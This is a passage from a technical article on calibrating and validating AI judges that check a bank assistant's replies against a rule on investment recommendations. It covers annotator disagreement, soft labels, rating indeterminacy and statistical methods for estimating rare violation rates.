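| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.373 | 0.681 | 0.494 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.417 | 0.654 | 0.421 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.325 | 0.637 | 0.479 | 0.560 |

VERDI did better on scientific claims, scoring 0.910 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.798 for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities were above 0.999 for at least 99.4% of verdicts, as expected when the verdict word follows written reasoning. For the Qwen models, the scores based on token probability were all below 0.5, so wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones.

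The comparison gives VERDI an advantage because only its score was fitted to labelled cases. An operator with labels could also reverse a ranking that is consistently backwards. For the largest Qwen model on news summaries, reversing the ranking would raise 0.325 to 0.675, slightly better than VERDI's 0.637.

The first signal also works poorly for some rules. In the paper's worked example, a judge checks three claims about a job applicant, finds two true and one invented, and rejects the text. Only one of the three steps agrees with the verdict (the paper counts two). But under the instructions, a single invented claim is enough for rejection, so the verdict follows from the answers. If a bank treats any one failed check as a violation, agreement would be low on many correct flags.

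Qi and colleagues also tested VERDI on eight production rubrics from the jobs company Indeed, where they work, with about 476 human-labelled outputs for each. On three rubrics that compare text with a source document, VERDI's AUROC for GPT-4.1-mini was between 0.825 and 0.915, compared with 0.706 to 0.840 for token probabilities. For GPT-5.4-mini on the same rubrics, sending 18% to 23% of verdicts to people for review would have caught 71% to 88% of the errors.

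On the rubric most like the bank's rule, which covers whether a text overpromises, VERDI had an AUROC of 0.459, no better than chance, while written confidence had 0.735. Both figures are rough because the judge made only about 19 errors on that rubric. But the result makes sense, because the judge can't tell whether a text overpromises just by matching claims to a document.

Most of VERDI's success may not depend on splitting the rule. It worked about as well on ordinary step-by-step explanations as on structured checks. On Indeed's data, the simple text features alone did as well as the full set for GPT-4.1-mini (an AUROC of 0.843 against 0.832), though somewhat worse for GPT-5.4-mini (0.717 against 0.754). VERDI also can't detect an error when the judge misreads something consistently. On the Wikipedia claims, the judge's reasoning mostly agreed with its verdict in 59% of its errors.

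### When the questions are narrower than the rule

A checklist can replace the rule with a narrower one. Suppose the bank's assistant praises fund X and lists only the drawbacks of every alternative. The reply passes the checklist because it doesn't tell the customer to buy the fund or call the fund suitable, but an officer would probably consider the reply a recommendation.

This happened in the security study, where the hand-written checks missed all twelve reports that left out a real risk their authors hadn't planned for. A checklist revised with labelled examples caught all twelve, because it included a question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. When Opus later reviewed that checklist, it deleted the question in nearly every system, in one case calling it vague. The bank could similarly add a question about whether a reply recommends a specific investment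 in any other way. That would bring back the unclear word "recommend", but mainly for replies the other questions don't cover.

Mazza and Levi look for such gaps automatically. They have Claude Opus 4.8 write cases on which the checklist and the full policy are likely to disagree, then label each case in a separate step by reading the policy. Revising the program with these cases raised accuracy by four to six points on three of the four tasks. The method can find clauses that the checklist left out, but it can't settle open questions about what the policy means, because the labels depend on how Opus reads it.

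Rewriting can also widen a rule. In an example from Malik and colleagues, the original guideline covered contracts that omit a requirement to mark documents as confidential, and the rewritten version also covers contracts that explicitly waive it. This change appears in a written formula, which the company's lawyers can inspect and correct. They would have no such formula if a judge applied the same wider reading in a single verdict.

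Splitting the rule also helps the bank see where people disagree. The five officers who split three to two on the index fund sentence may all agree that it names a fund and doesn't tell the customer to buy it. If they differ only on whether "many people your age" presents the fund as suitable, the bank needs a ruling on that phrase.

But the judge may attach its doubt to the wrong question. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited good answers so that they broke known criteria, then asked two models which criteria each answer broke. The models named exactly the right criteria in only 11% to 42% of cases, depending on the model, the kind of edit and the method. Asking about broad categories first, and skipping the detailed questions when a category looked fine, usually lowered these rates. The bank should therefore ask about suitability even when the judge finds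 no named product, in case the judge has overlooked "such as X".

A list of conditions is also a poor fit for a rule that weighs factors against each other, as the SEC's guidance on recommendations does, because a formula of ands and ors can't express how much each factor counts. A model trained on officers' verdicts can learn weights, but it will weigh the factors as those officers did. The bank could also have the judge apply the original rule in one step and send an officer the replies for which that verdict differs from the checklist's. The reply that praises fund X would probably be among them.

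## Annotation studies of cases on which people disagree

To check whether a judge is calibrated, the bank has to compare the judge's probabilities with labels, but when officers disagree about the index fund sentence, it has no single label. Researchers who collect several people's answers to each case have to decide how to handle such disagreements, and their choice affects which judge looks well calibrated.

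### Three targets for one probability

Suppose ten officers read the sentence and six call it a violation. The judge's violation probability could then be a prediction of

- the majority's answer, which is "violation"
- the answer of one officer picked at random, which is "violation" 60% of the time
- whether "violation" is among the answers that the rule reasonably allows, which could be true of "compliant" as well.

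Take one judge that gives the sentence a violation probability of 0.99 and another that gives it 0.6. Against the majority label, the first has a Brier score of 0.0001 and the second has 0.16. Against the individual officers, the expected score for a probability p is

$$0.6(1-p)^2 + 0.4p^2$$

which is 0.39 for the first judge and 0.24 for the second. The order reverses, so a bank that chooses its judge by majority labels will favour overconfidence on contested cases.

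If a share q of officers say "violation", the expected score equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The judge controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. The second term comes from the officers' disagreement. Here it is 0.24, which is the best expected score any judge can get on this sentence.

Even a judge that predicts the majority's verdict shouldn't assign a probability of 0.99 to "violation", because the ten officers are only a sample of the bank's compliance department. If the bank had no idea beforehand how the whole department would split, six votes out of ten for "violation" give a 73% chance that most of the department would vote the same way.

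The right calibration target depends on who will decide the case. If a committee will vote, the bank needs the probability that a majority would object. If a single official will rule on a complaint, and officials vary as much as the officers do, it needs the probability that a random reader would object. With a 6 to 4 split, the bank would flag the reply under either target, since the probabilities of 0.6 for a random officer and 0.73 for the majority are both above its review band of 0.056 to 0.5. The choice matters more when only one officer in ten objects. The probability for a random officer is then about 0.1, which falls inside the review band, but the chance that most of the department would object is only about 0.006, so a judge calibrated to majority answers would let the reply through.

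### Scoring a judge against the split

A soft label keeps the split as a pair of shares, here 0.6 for "violation" and 0.4 for "compliant". Researchers have several ways to measure how far a judge's probabilities are from these shares. Cross-entropy is the log loss averaged over the annotators' answers. With q<sub>k</sub> for the share of annotators who chose answer k and p<sub>k</sub> for the judge's probability of it,

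$$\text{CE}(q, p) = -\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

$$\text{JS}(q, p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{m_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{m_k}$$

The table shows how four judges would score on the index fund sentence. Lower is better in every column.

| Violation probability | Brier, majority label | Brier, individual officers | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon |
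|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.39 | 1.85 | 0.14 |
| 0.9999 | almost 0 | 0.40 | 3.68 | 0.16 |

On contested cases, cross-entropy keeps rising as the judge approaches certainty, while Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 0.69. Cross-entropy is therefore better for detecting a judge that gives these cases extreme probabilities. However, its minimum is above zero whenever people disagree, so a high value may only mean that the cases were contested.

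These measures need reliable shares, and a few annotators can't provide them. If 60% of all officers would call the sentence a violation, two officers picked at random agree 52% of the time, which makes the soft label 1 or 0. When both say "violation", the judge that correctly gave 0.6 has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.16, slightly worse than the 0.99 judge's divergence from the true split. Five officers split three to two for "violation" only 35% of the time, and the majority says "compliant" 32% of the time. Even with ten officers, the share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

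This noise averages out over many cases when cross-entropy or the Brier score is computed against individual answers, so one or two officers per reply can be enough to compare judges. It doesn't fully average out with Jensen–Shannon divergence. For example, with one officer per case and a true share of 0.6, a judge that outputs 0.65 scores slightly better on average than one that outputs 0.6. The bank needs many officers per reply mainly to find out which replies are contested.

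### Letting people choose both answers

Another problem is that an officer who finds both answers reasonable still has to pick one, and adding more officers won't fix that.

| | Only "violation" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Only "compliant" is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Department B | 3 | 5 | 2 |

If three of the five undecided officers in department B pick "violation", both departments report a 6 to 4 split, even though the officers in department A hold opposing views and half of those in B think the rule allows either answer.

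*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, by Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, studies what this does to the choice of a judge. Its alternative to a forced choice is the response set, in which a rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply. The researchers model the link between the two as

$$O = F\,E\,\theta$$

where θ is the share of people who would hold each response set on careful reading, E describes how often they report a different set by mistake, F gives the probability of each forced answer for each reported set, and O is the resulting split. If department B makes no mistakes, its share of "violation" answers is 1 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.6.

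Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no mistakes, O does not determine θ unless the instructions tell raters how to handle cases where both answers are reasonable. In the example of the two departments, different values of θ lead to the same split. Adding an option such as "maybe", and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable, makes it possible to recover their original views.

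Language models also resolve such cases in their own ways. Suppose a model rates both answers as reasonable in exactly the cases where the officers do, but always picks "compliant" when it has to choose. It will score poorly on agreement with the majority label. A model that fails to detect the ambiguity may score higher if it happens to pick the same side as most officers.

The researchers measured this tendency as β, the probability that a rater who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. If "violation" is the positive answer, two of the four officers in department B who picked "compliant" would also have accepted "violation", so β is 0.5. On the task of judging whether summaries were fluent, the models' estimated β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

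The published study covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. For each measure of agreement with people, the researchers selected the judge that scored best, then checked whether it led to the same decisions as people's response sets in later use and how accurately it estimated the overall rate of a property such as toxicity. Judges selected on forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected on response sets.

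An earlier version tested eight judges. On a toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh on forced choices, but Mistral Small was the best at reproducing decisions based on response sets, and Claude was 30% worse. On the fluency task, choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude Sonnet 3.5, as one forced-choice measure recommended, added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. The usual measure did pick the best judge on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

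The 31% is the largest loss, and such figures rest partly on simulated data. The researchers collected response sets from the models but only forced choices from people, so they simulated people's response sets under a range of values for β, each applied to all the cases in a task. The study gives good reason to think that forced choices can mislead, but the bank can't use it to estimate how often its officers find both answers reasonable.

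When only forced choices are available, the researchers recommend a soft-label measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the people's distribution to the judge's. It equals cross-entropy minus a term that depends only on the people's distribution, so both measures rank judges in the same order. It did almost as well as response sets until people's β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Above that, response sets were clearly better, and 100 cases with both kinds of answer were enough to estimate the link between the two.

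The bank could therefore ask its officers to judge 100 replies both ways, with a forced choice and with a response set. Response sets take more thought, but they separate two decisions: the officers say which readings of the rule are reasonable, and the bank decides what to do when there is more than one. It might treat a reply as a violation whenever at least 30% of officers accept "violation" as an answer. Both departments would then block the index fund sentence, since 60% of officers in A and 80% in B accept that answer.

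### How often people agree that a rule was broken

Agreement is fairly high for some chatbot rules. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules meant to stop chatbots from encouraging unhealthy attachment, such as bans on excessive flattery, made-up personal details and tricks to prolong a conversation. In one test, six annotators labelled 90 cases, with two annotators per case. The two annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (a kappa of 0.76), and the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with them 86.7% of the time (0.71).

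That test had few cases for some rules, so the researchers ran another with 180 new cases, 20 for each of nine rules. The table shows the results overall and for four of the rules.

| Rule against | Two people agree | Claude Opus 4.6 agrees with a person | GPT-5.4 agrees | Gemini 3.1 Pro agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up personal details | 95% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| Tricks to prolong the conversation | 95% | 82.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
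| Flattery | 90% | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| Artificially human speech | 75% | 82.5% | 62.5% | 82.5% |
| All nine rules | 86.7% | 82.2% | 71.7% | 79.4% |

Each row for a single rule comes from only 20 cases, so small differences mean little, but the result for flattery is still striking. People mostly agreed about whether praise was excessive, and the three judges agreed with one another more on flattery than on most other rules over the full set of chatbot replies. But the judges often disagreed with the people, so agreement among judges was again a poor sign that a case was easy.

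On artificially human speech, two of the judges agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. A judge can match or beat human agreement even if it has no ability to identify which cases people disagree on. If 60% of people would call a case a violation, two random people agree 52% of the time, while a judge that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a random person 60% of the time.

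Two labels per case are also too few to tell why people disagreed. They disagreed on 13.3% of the 180 cases, which could happen if about a quarter of the cases divided opinion evenly and everyone agreed on the rest, or if every case had a clear answer and each person had about a 7% chance of getting it wrong. The bank would need to clarify its rule in the first situation and have someone check the labels in the second. In both, the best possible average Brier score against individual answers is about 0.067, half the rate of disagreement.

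The annotators belonged to the researchers' own group and may have shared an understanding of the rules, so officers at a bank might agree less often. The comparison between judges also favours Claude, because Huang and colleagues revised the wording of the rules until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading. Other judges applied the same wording differently. For example, GPT-5.4 found tricks to prolong the conversation in 79.3% of the replies tested for this, and Claude in 49.3%.

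### The letter of a rule and its purpose

People who understand a rule can still disagree because they give different weight to its wording and its purpose. The standard example in legal philosophy is a sign that bans vehicles from a park. H. L. A. Hart thought the ban plainly covers a car but asked whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working military truck that some citizens want to put in the park as a war memorial. He argued that the truck is obviously allowed, and that we see this only by considering the ban's purpose.

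Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, studied this dispute in experiments on ordinary people and found evidence that they give priority to a rule's text. Later experiments found that purpose matters too. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested people and language models on stories about four rules, including the vehicle ban and a restaurant's ban on dogs. A noisy pet dog violates both the text and the purpose of the dog ban, a well-trained guide dog violates only the text, and a misbehaving pet monkey violates only the purpose.

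The researchers compared 115 people with 240 runs of each of four models from 2024. Half of the experiment used published stories, which the models might have memorised, and the other half used new ones. The rule's text and its purpose both affected the answers of people and of every model. People relied on the text slightly less in the new stories, which the researchers hadn't expected, and so did all four models. This is good evidence that the models had learned something general about how people apply rules.

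The models matched people's average answers more closely than they matched the spread of those answers. Nunes and colleagues set each model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to bring the spread of its answers as close as possible to the spread among people. Even so, the typical standard deviation for a single story was 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.57 for GPT-4o, against 1.16 for people. It was about 0.70 for Gemini and Llama, a difference from people that was not statistically significant. Across the paper's five experiments, which covered 13 models, the models' answers varied less than people's.

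If the bank's judge behaves similarly, repeated runs will understate how much officers disagree. The bank could instead ask the judge to predict what share of its officers would call a reply a violation, then score those predictions against soft labels.

The index fund sentence has the same structure as the monkey in the restaurant. It doesn't literally tell the customer to buy anything, but it may defeat the rule's purpose if that purpose is to stop the bank from steering customers towards products that nobody has checked for suitability. The opposite case is a reply that tells a customer to keep the fund a human adviser chose for them last week. It recommends a specific investment, but an officer who cares about purpose might let it pass.

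How much weight a judge gives to a rule's text and to its purpose can also depend on its reasoning effort. Nunes and colleagues detected no difference at higher effort for most of the reasoning models they tested, but GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 gave more weight to purpose. A bank that raises its judge's reasoning effort should therefore check how it judges replies where text and purpose conflict.

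Asking people to compare cases can show what kind of disagreement the bank has. In *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, participants saw pairs of possible vehicles and, depending on their group, chose the better example of a vehicle, the worse violation of the park sign or the bigger nuisance in a park. Both the rule's wording and the intention behind it influenced which violation people thought was worse. The bank could show officers two replies and ask which is the worse violation. If officers rank the replies in the same order but disagree about how bad a reply must be to break the rule, one ruling on that threshold might settle most disputes. If they disagree about the order, they probably weigh the rule's wording and purpose differently, and the bank has to decide which takes priority.

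The answer may depend on who the annotators are. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes an earlier study that tested language models with experiments designed for judges. The models tended to follow the law and ignore legally irrelevant facts, which made them more like law students than judges. If a bank collects labels from trainees because they are cheaper, its model may agree closely with those labels, but the bank may learn little about how senior officers would rule.

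### Which disagreements to remove

Researchers who take a "perspectivist" view treat annotators' disagreement as information that evaluation should preserve. Their case is strongest for concepts such as toxicity, where people from different cultures can reasonably differ and no one has the authority to decide for everyone. A majority label would discard the minority's view, and better training would mostly teach annotators to repeat the trainer's opinion.

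Compliance departments usually take the opposite view. Two customers who get the same reply should be treated the same, which won't happen if the result depends on which officer reads the reply. The bank also wrote the rule, so within the limits of the law it can settle the question with a written ruling. If the ruling bans such sentences, an officer who still answers "compliant" has made a mistake.

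The two views conflict less than they seem to. Guerdan and colleagues want to preserve disagreement in evaluation, but they first recommend writing instructions that tell raters how to resolve unclear cases, and using response sets only where that isn't possible. The bank can clarify much of its rule this way, but not a regulator's definition of a recommendation. For cases that depend on that definition, the split among the officers may be the best available estimate of how an outside decision could go.

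The bank needs to find out what caused a disagreement before removing it. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates ambiguity, where the instruction lacks the context needed to know what someone meant, from vagueness, where a concept is poorly defined. If officers agree once they see the customer's earlier messages, the case was ambiguous. If an officer judges the same reply differently a month later and calls the first answer a mistake, the cause was probably inattention. If officers have all the facts and stand by their conflicting answers, the bank has a vague rule to clarify. The audit of ambiguous rules on Reddit, described later, examines this problem in real moderation.

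Training annotators can also hide disagreement that still matters. Suppose the bank trains its officers to treat "many people your age" as harmless, and their agreement rises to 95%. A judge calibrated on the new labels then gives such replies a violation probability near zero. If the regulator's staff would still split 6 to 4, the judge's probabilities have become less accurate for the regulator's decision, which could cost the bank most. To detect this, the bank could have people outside the department label a small random sample each year without seeing the internal rulings.

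## Statistical analysis of judging when violations are rare

Many of the test sets described so far contain a large share of violations, but a bank's assistant in daily use might break the rule only once in 1,000 replies. At that rate, a judge with excellent test results can be wrong about most of the replies it flags.

### One violation in a thousand

Suppose the judge flags 95% of violations and 1% of compliant replies. Out of 100,000 replies, it would flag 1,094.

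| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Compliant | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged replies, about 9%, are violations. This share is the judge's precision, which medical researchers call the positive predictive value. With π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false alarm rate, *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives it as

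$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The same judge would have a precision of 99% on a test set in which half of the replies are violations. At the bank, raising recall to 100% would increase precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would increase precision to 49%.

The bank counts a false alarm as 1, a miss as 9 and a review as 0.5. If it blocks every flagged reply, the 999 false alarms and five misses add up to 1,044. If it switches the judge off and lets every reply through, the 100 misses add up to 900. If a reliable officer reads every flagged reply, the total falls to 592. With these weights, the judge is worth using only to select replies for officers to read.

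### Why average measures mislead

When one reply in 1,000 is a violation, a judge that calls every reply compliant is right 99.9% of the time, while the judge in the table is right 99.0%. AUROC doesn't reveal the low precision either, because it is 0.97 for the judge in the table whether violations make up half of the replies or one in 1,000.

ECE can be just as misleading. We can compare three judges by computing ECE and the Brier score on their violation probabilities. Judge A gives every reply a probability of 0.001. Judges B and C flag the same replies as the judge in the table, and both give unflagged replies the correct probability, 0.00005. B also gives flagged replies the correct probability, 0.087, but C gives them 0.9.

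| Judge | ECE | Brier score | Violations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always 0.001 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0% |
| B, correct probabilities | 0 | 0.0009 | 95% |
| C, flagged replies at 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.0082 | 95% |

Judge A has a perfect ECE but identifies no violations. Judge C's scores for flagged replies are ten times too high, but its ECE is below 0.01 because those replies are only about 1% of the total. The Brier score reflects C's overconfidence but barely differs between A and B. C also has a much worse Brier score than A, although a recalibration map could turn C into B and nothing could make A useful.

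*TCE* (2023) describes a similar problem in real data. On a heavily imbalanced set of web pages, several of five algorithms had small calibration errors by the usual measures, but none was well calibrated by a measure based on statistical tests. In *Explain then Rank* (2024), which studied search results, a model that bunched its scores at the low end had a lower ECE than one whose scores covered more of the scale. When the researchers balanced the classes, the second model had the lower ECE.

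### What to report instead

The bank should report precision and recall at the cut-off it will use to decide which replies to act on, with a 95% confidence interval for each. If a test contains ten violations and the judge flags all ten, the interval for its recall runs from 69% to 100%. If it flags 95 out of 100 violations, the interval is 89% to 98%.

Recall at a fixed false alarm rate is also useful if the limit suits the base rate. Chegini and colleagues compared judges at a 1% limit, which in the bank's case allows more than ten false alarms for every violation caught. A 0.1% limit would suit the bank better, but testing it takes many compliant replies. With 1,000 compliant replies, the limit allows only one false alarm, so a single unusual reply could decide the result.

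Calibration matters most among the high scores. Suppose the bank labels 200 replies with scores above 0.9 and finds 20 violations. The true rate in that range is probably between 7% and 15%, so the scores are far too high. Narrower score ranges would give more detail, but *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that estimates from ranges with few cases are very noisy. The bank should report how many labels each estimate is based on.

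### Choosing which replies to label

The bank would need to label about 100,000 randomly chosen replies to find 100 violations. It can find that many with far fewer labels by labelling a larger share of the replies that the judge flags.

Suppose the assistant writes a million replies in a month. The judge flags 10,940 of them, including 950 of the 1,000 violations. If the bank labels 1,000 flagged replies and 1,000 unflagged ones, it can expect about 87 violations in the first group and none in the second. Simply pooling the labels would give a violation rate of 4.4%, so the bank has to weight each group by its share of all replies:

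$$\hat{\pi} = \sum_j w_j \times \frac{\text{violations found in group } j}{\text{labels in group } j} = 0.01094 \times \frac{87}{1000} + 0.98906 \times \frac{0}{1000} = 0.00095$$

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased even if the scores are badly calibrated, because the scores are used only to sort cases into groups. The labeled cases in each group must be a random sample of that group.

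The misses are much harder to measure. If a sample of 1,000 unflagged replies contains no violations, the violation rate among unflagged replies could still be up to about 0.3%. That would mean almost 3,000 misses in the month and a recall as low as 24% for the judge. There is also a 5% chance that the sample contains one of the 50 real misses. That reply would stand for 989 others and double the estimated overall violation rate.

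To estimate the violation rate as precisely as possible, the bank should use about 70% of its labels on unflagged replies. About 10,200 labels split this way would give as precise an estimate as 100,000 labels on randomly chosen replies. Even if none of the roughly 7,100 labeled unflagged replies contained a violation, recall could still be as low as 70%.

An operator can also make the chance of selection rise gradually with a risk score, instead of using two groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, which estimates the share of views that go to policy-violating content. Existing safety models supply the risk scores, a language model labels the sampled items, and the system weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. Over a year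 of daily use, sampling by risk raised the share of violations in the samples 6 to 11 times in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone.

Relying too heavily on risk scores to select items makes the estimate worse. In a simulation with 10,000 labels and a violation rate of 0.5%, Dobi and colleagues selected items in proportion to their risk score, which narrowed the interval by about 46%. When they used the fourth power of the score instead, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

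*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found the same weakness in importance sampling, which draws rare failures more often than they normally occur and then reweights them. With 1,024 labelled outputs per estimate, the method tracked failure rates down to a few in 100,000, while the same number of direct samples usually contained no failures. But where the sampling rarely reached the failures, the estimates were far too low, or far too high if one failure turned up.

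### Correcting a probability for a new base rate

Suppose the bank fitted its recalibration map on a test set in which half of the replies were violations. In daily use, the corrected probabilities will be much too high. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the standard remedy from Bayes' theorem. In terms of odds, the bank multiplies the old odds of a violation by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones:

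$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

A probability of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. The base-rate odds fall from 1 in the test set to 1/999 in use, so the adjusted odds are 19/999, a probability of 0.019. The bank would let this reply through because its review band starts at 0.056.

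Small errors in probabilities near 1 now matter a great deal. If the correct probability in the test set was 0.99 instead of 0.95, the correct new probability is 0.09, which is high enough that an officer should read the reply. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that the correction doesn't change the size of an error in the log-odds, but can increase or decrease the resulting error in the probability.

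The formula assumes that violations and compliant replies each look the same as before and that only their proportions have changed. This assumption fails if the test violations were blatant, such as "put your savings in fund X today", while the assistant's real violations resemble the index fund sentence. The assumption also failed often in Afrin and Shihab's transfer tests, where a version of this correction did harm about half the time.

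Sometimes the bank shouldn't apply the formula even though the violation rate has changed. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) distinguishes changes caused by selecting cases by their label, as in a balanced test set, from changes caused by a new mix of inputs. If more customers start asking which fund to buy, the assistant may write risky replies more often, but any given reply could be as likely to be a violation as before. Multiplying its odds would then count the change twice. The bank also doesn't need the formula when it labels more high-scoring replies, because this leaves the violation rate at each score unchanged.

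### Estimating the violation rate from the flagged rate

The bank may also want to know how often its assistant breaks the rule, without labelling a new sample every month. The flagged rate, q, combines the violations the judge catches with its false alarms:

$$q = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Rearranging gives q − f = π(r − f), and therefore

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that it fails when r equals f, because the test then flags both classes equally often and the share of cases flagged doesn't depend on the true rate. In the bank's case, the estimate is (0.01094 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is correct but depends heavily on the false alarm rate.

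| Assumed false alarm rate | Assumed recall | Estimated violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 95% | 0.100% |
| 1.1% | 95% | −0.006%, or effectively zero |
| 0.9% | 95% | 0.206% |
| 1.0% | 80% | 0.119% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false alarm rate can reduce the estimate to zero or double it, while an error of 15 points in recall changes it by a fifth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a related method. In the bank's case, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate would bias that method's estimate 999 times as much as an equal error in recall.

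Measuring a false alarm rate of 1% to within 0.1 points takes about 40,000 labelled compliant replies. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise the common practice of treating such error rates as known and note that the estimator often gives negative rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* deals with the first problem by including the uncertainty about r and f in the variance. For n judged replies, m₀ labelled compliant replies and m₁ labelled violations, the variance is approximately

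$$\text{Var}(\hat{\pi}) \approx \frac{1}{(r-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{\pi^2 r(1-r)}{m_1}\right]$$

With a million verdicts, 10,000 labelled compliant replies and 100 labelled violations, the standard error is 0.106 percentage points, slightly larger than the violation rate. Almost all of it comes from the formula's middle term. By this formula, the bank should label about 460 compliant replies for every violation. Under the paper's simpler rule, the ratio would be only 40 to 1, because that rule uses the flagged rate in place of the true rate, and here the flagged rate is eleven times as high.

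In the paper's simulations, the judge accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. With 200 labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true share of correct answers about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw verdicts almost always missed it. The simulations varied that share in steps of five percentage points, so they didn't cover rates like the bank's.

As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues apply the correction only once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate. The bank is far past that point, since 91% of its flags are false alarms.

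### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need separate estimates of recall and the false alarm rate. The bank labels a random sample, measures how far the judge's flagged rate in that sample is from the true rate, and subtracts the difference from the flagged rate for all replies. A later version, PPI++, starts with the violation rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction, λ, of the difference between the two flagged rates:

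$$\hat{\pi}_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\hat{q}_{\text{all}} - \hat{q}_{\text{sample}})$$

If the bank labels 10,000 random replies and finds 12 violations, but the judge flags 120 of the same replies, the flagged rate in this sample is 1.08 percentage points too high. PPI subtracts this difference from 1.094% and gets 0.014%. A few extra false alarms in the sample push the estimate far below the true rate of 0.1%. The best λ for this judge is about 0.086, so PPI++ gives 0.12% + 0.086 × (1.094% − 1.20%) = 0.111%.

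In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that, with large samples, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. They also prove that PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest possible variance for yes-or-no verdicts. The table shows the results of applying their formulas to the bank, with 10,000 labels, a million verdicts and a true rate of 0.1%. It also shows the results of using labels alone.

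| Method | Standard error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.107 |
| PPI | 0.100 |
| Random labels alone | 0.032 |
| PPI++ | 0.030 |
| Labels alone, 70% of them on unflagged replies | 0.010 |

With random labels, a million verdicts reduce the standard error by only about 4%. Rogan-Gladen and PPI are much worse than ignoring the judge. But when the bank uses the judge's flags to choose which replies people read, the standard error falls by two thirds. (These are large-sample formulas, and a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten violations, so the figures are rough.)

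The published tests mostly involve more common outcomes. Chen and colleagues simulated rates from 10% to 90%. They also estimated how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, labelling 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons. The average width of the 90% intervals was 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were of little use because, on average, they covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

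Choi and colleagues calculated when correcting a judge's verdicts takes fewer human labels than checking randomly chosen answers directly. They had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, and correction needed fewer labels in only 6 of 56 pairings. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as direct checking. By the same formula, the bank would need about eleven times as many.

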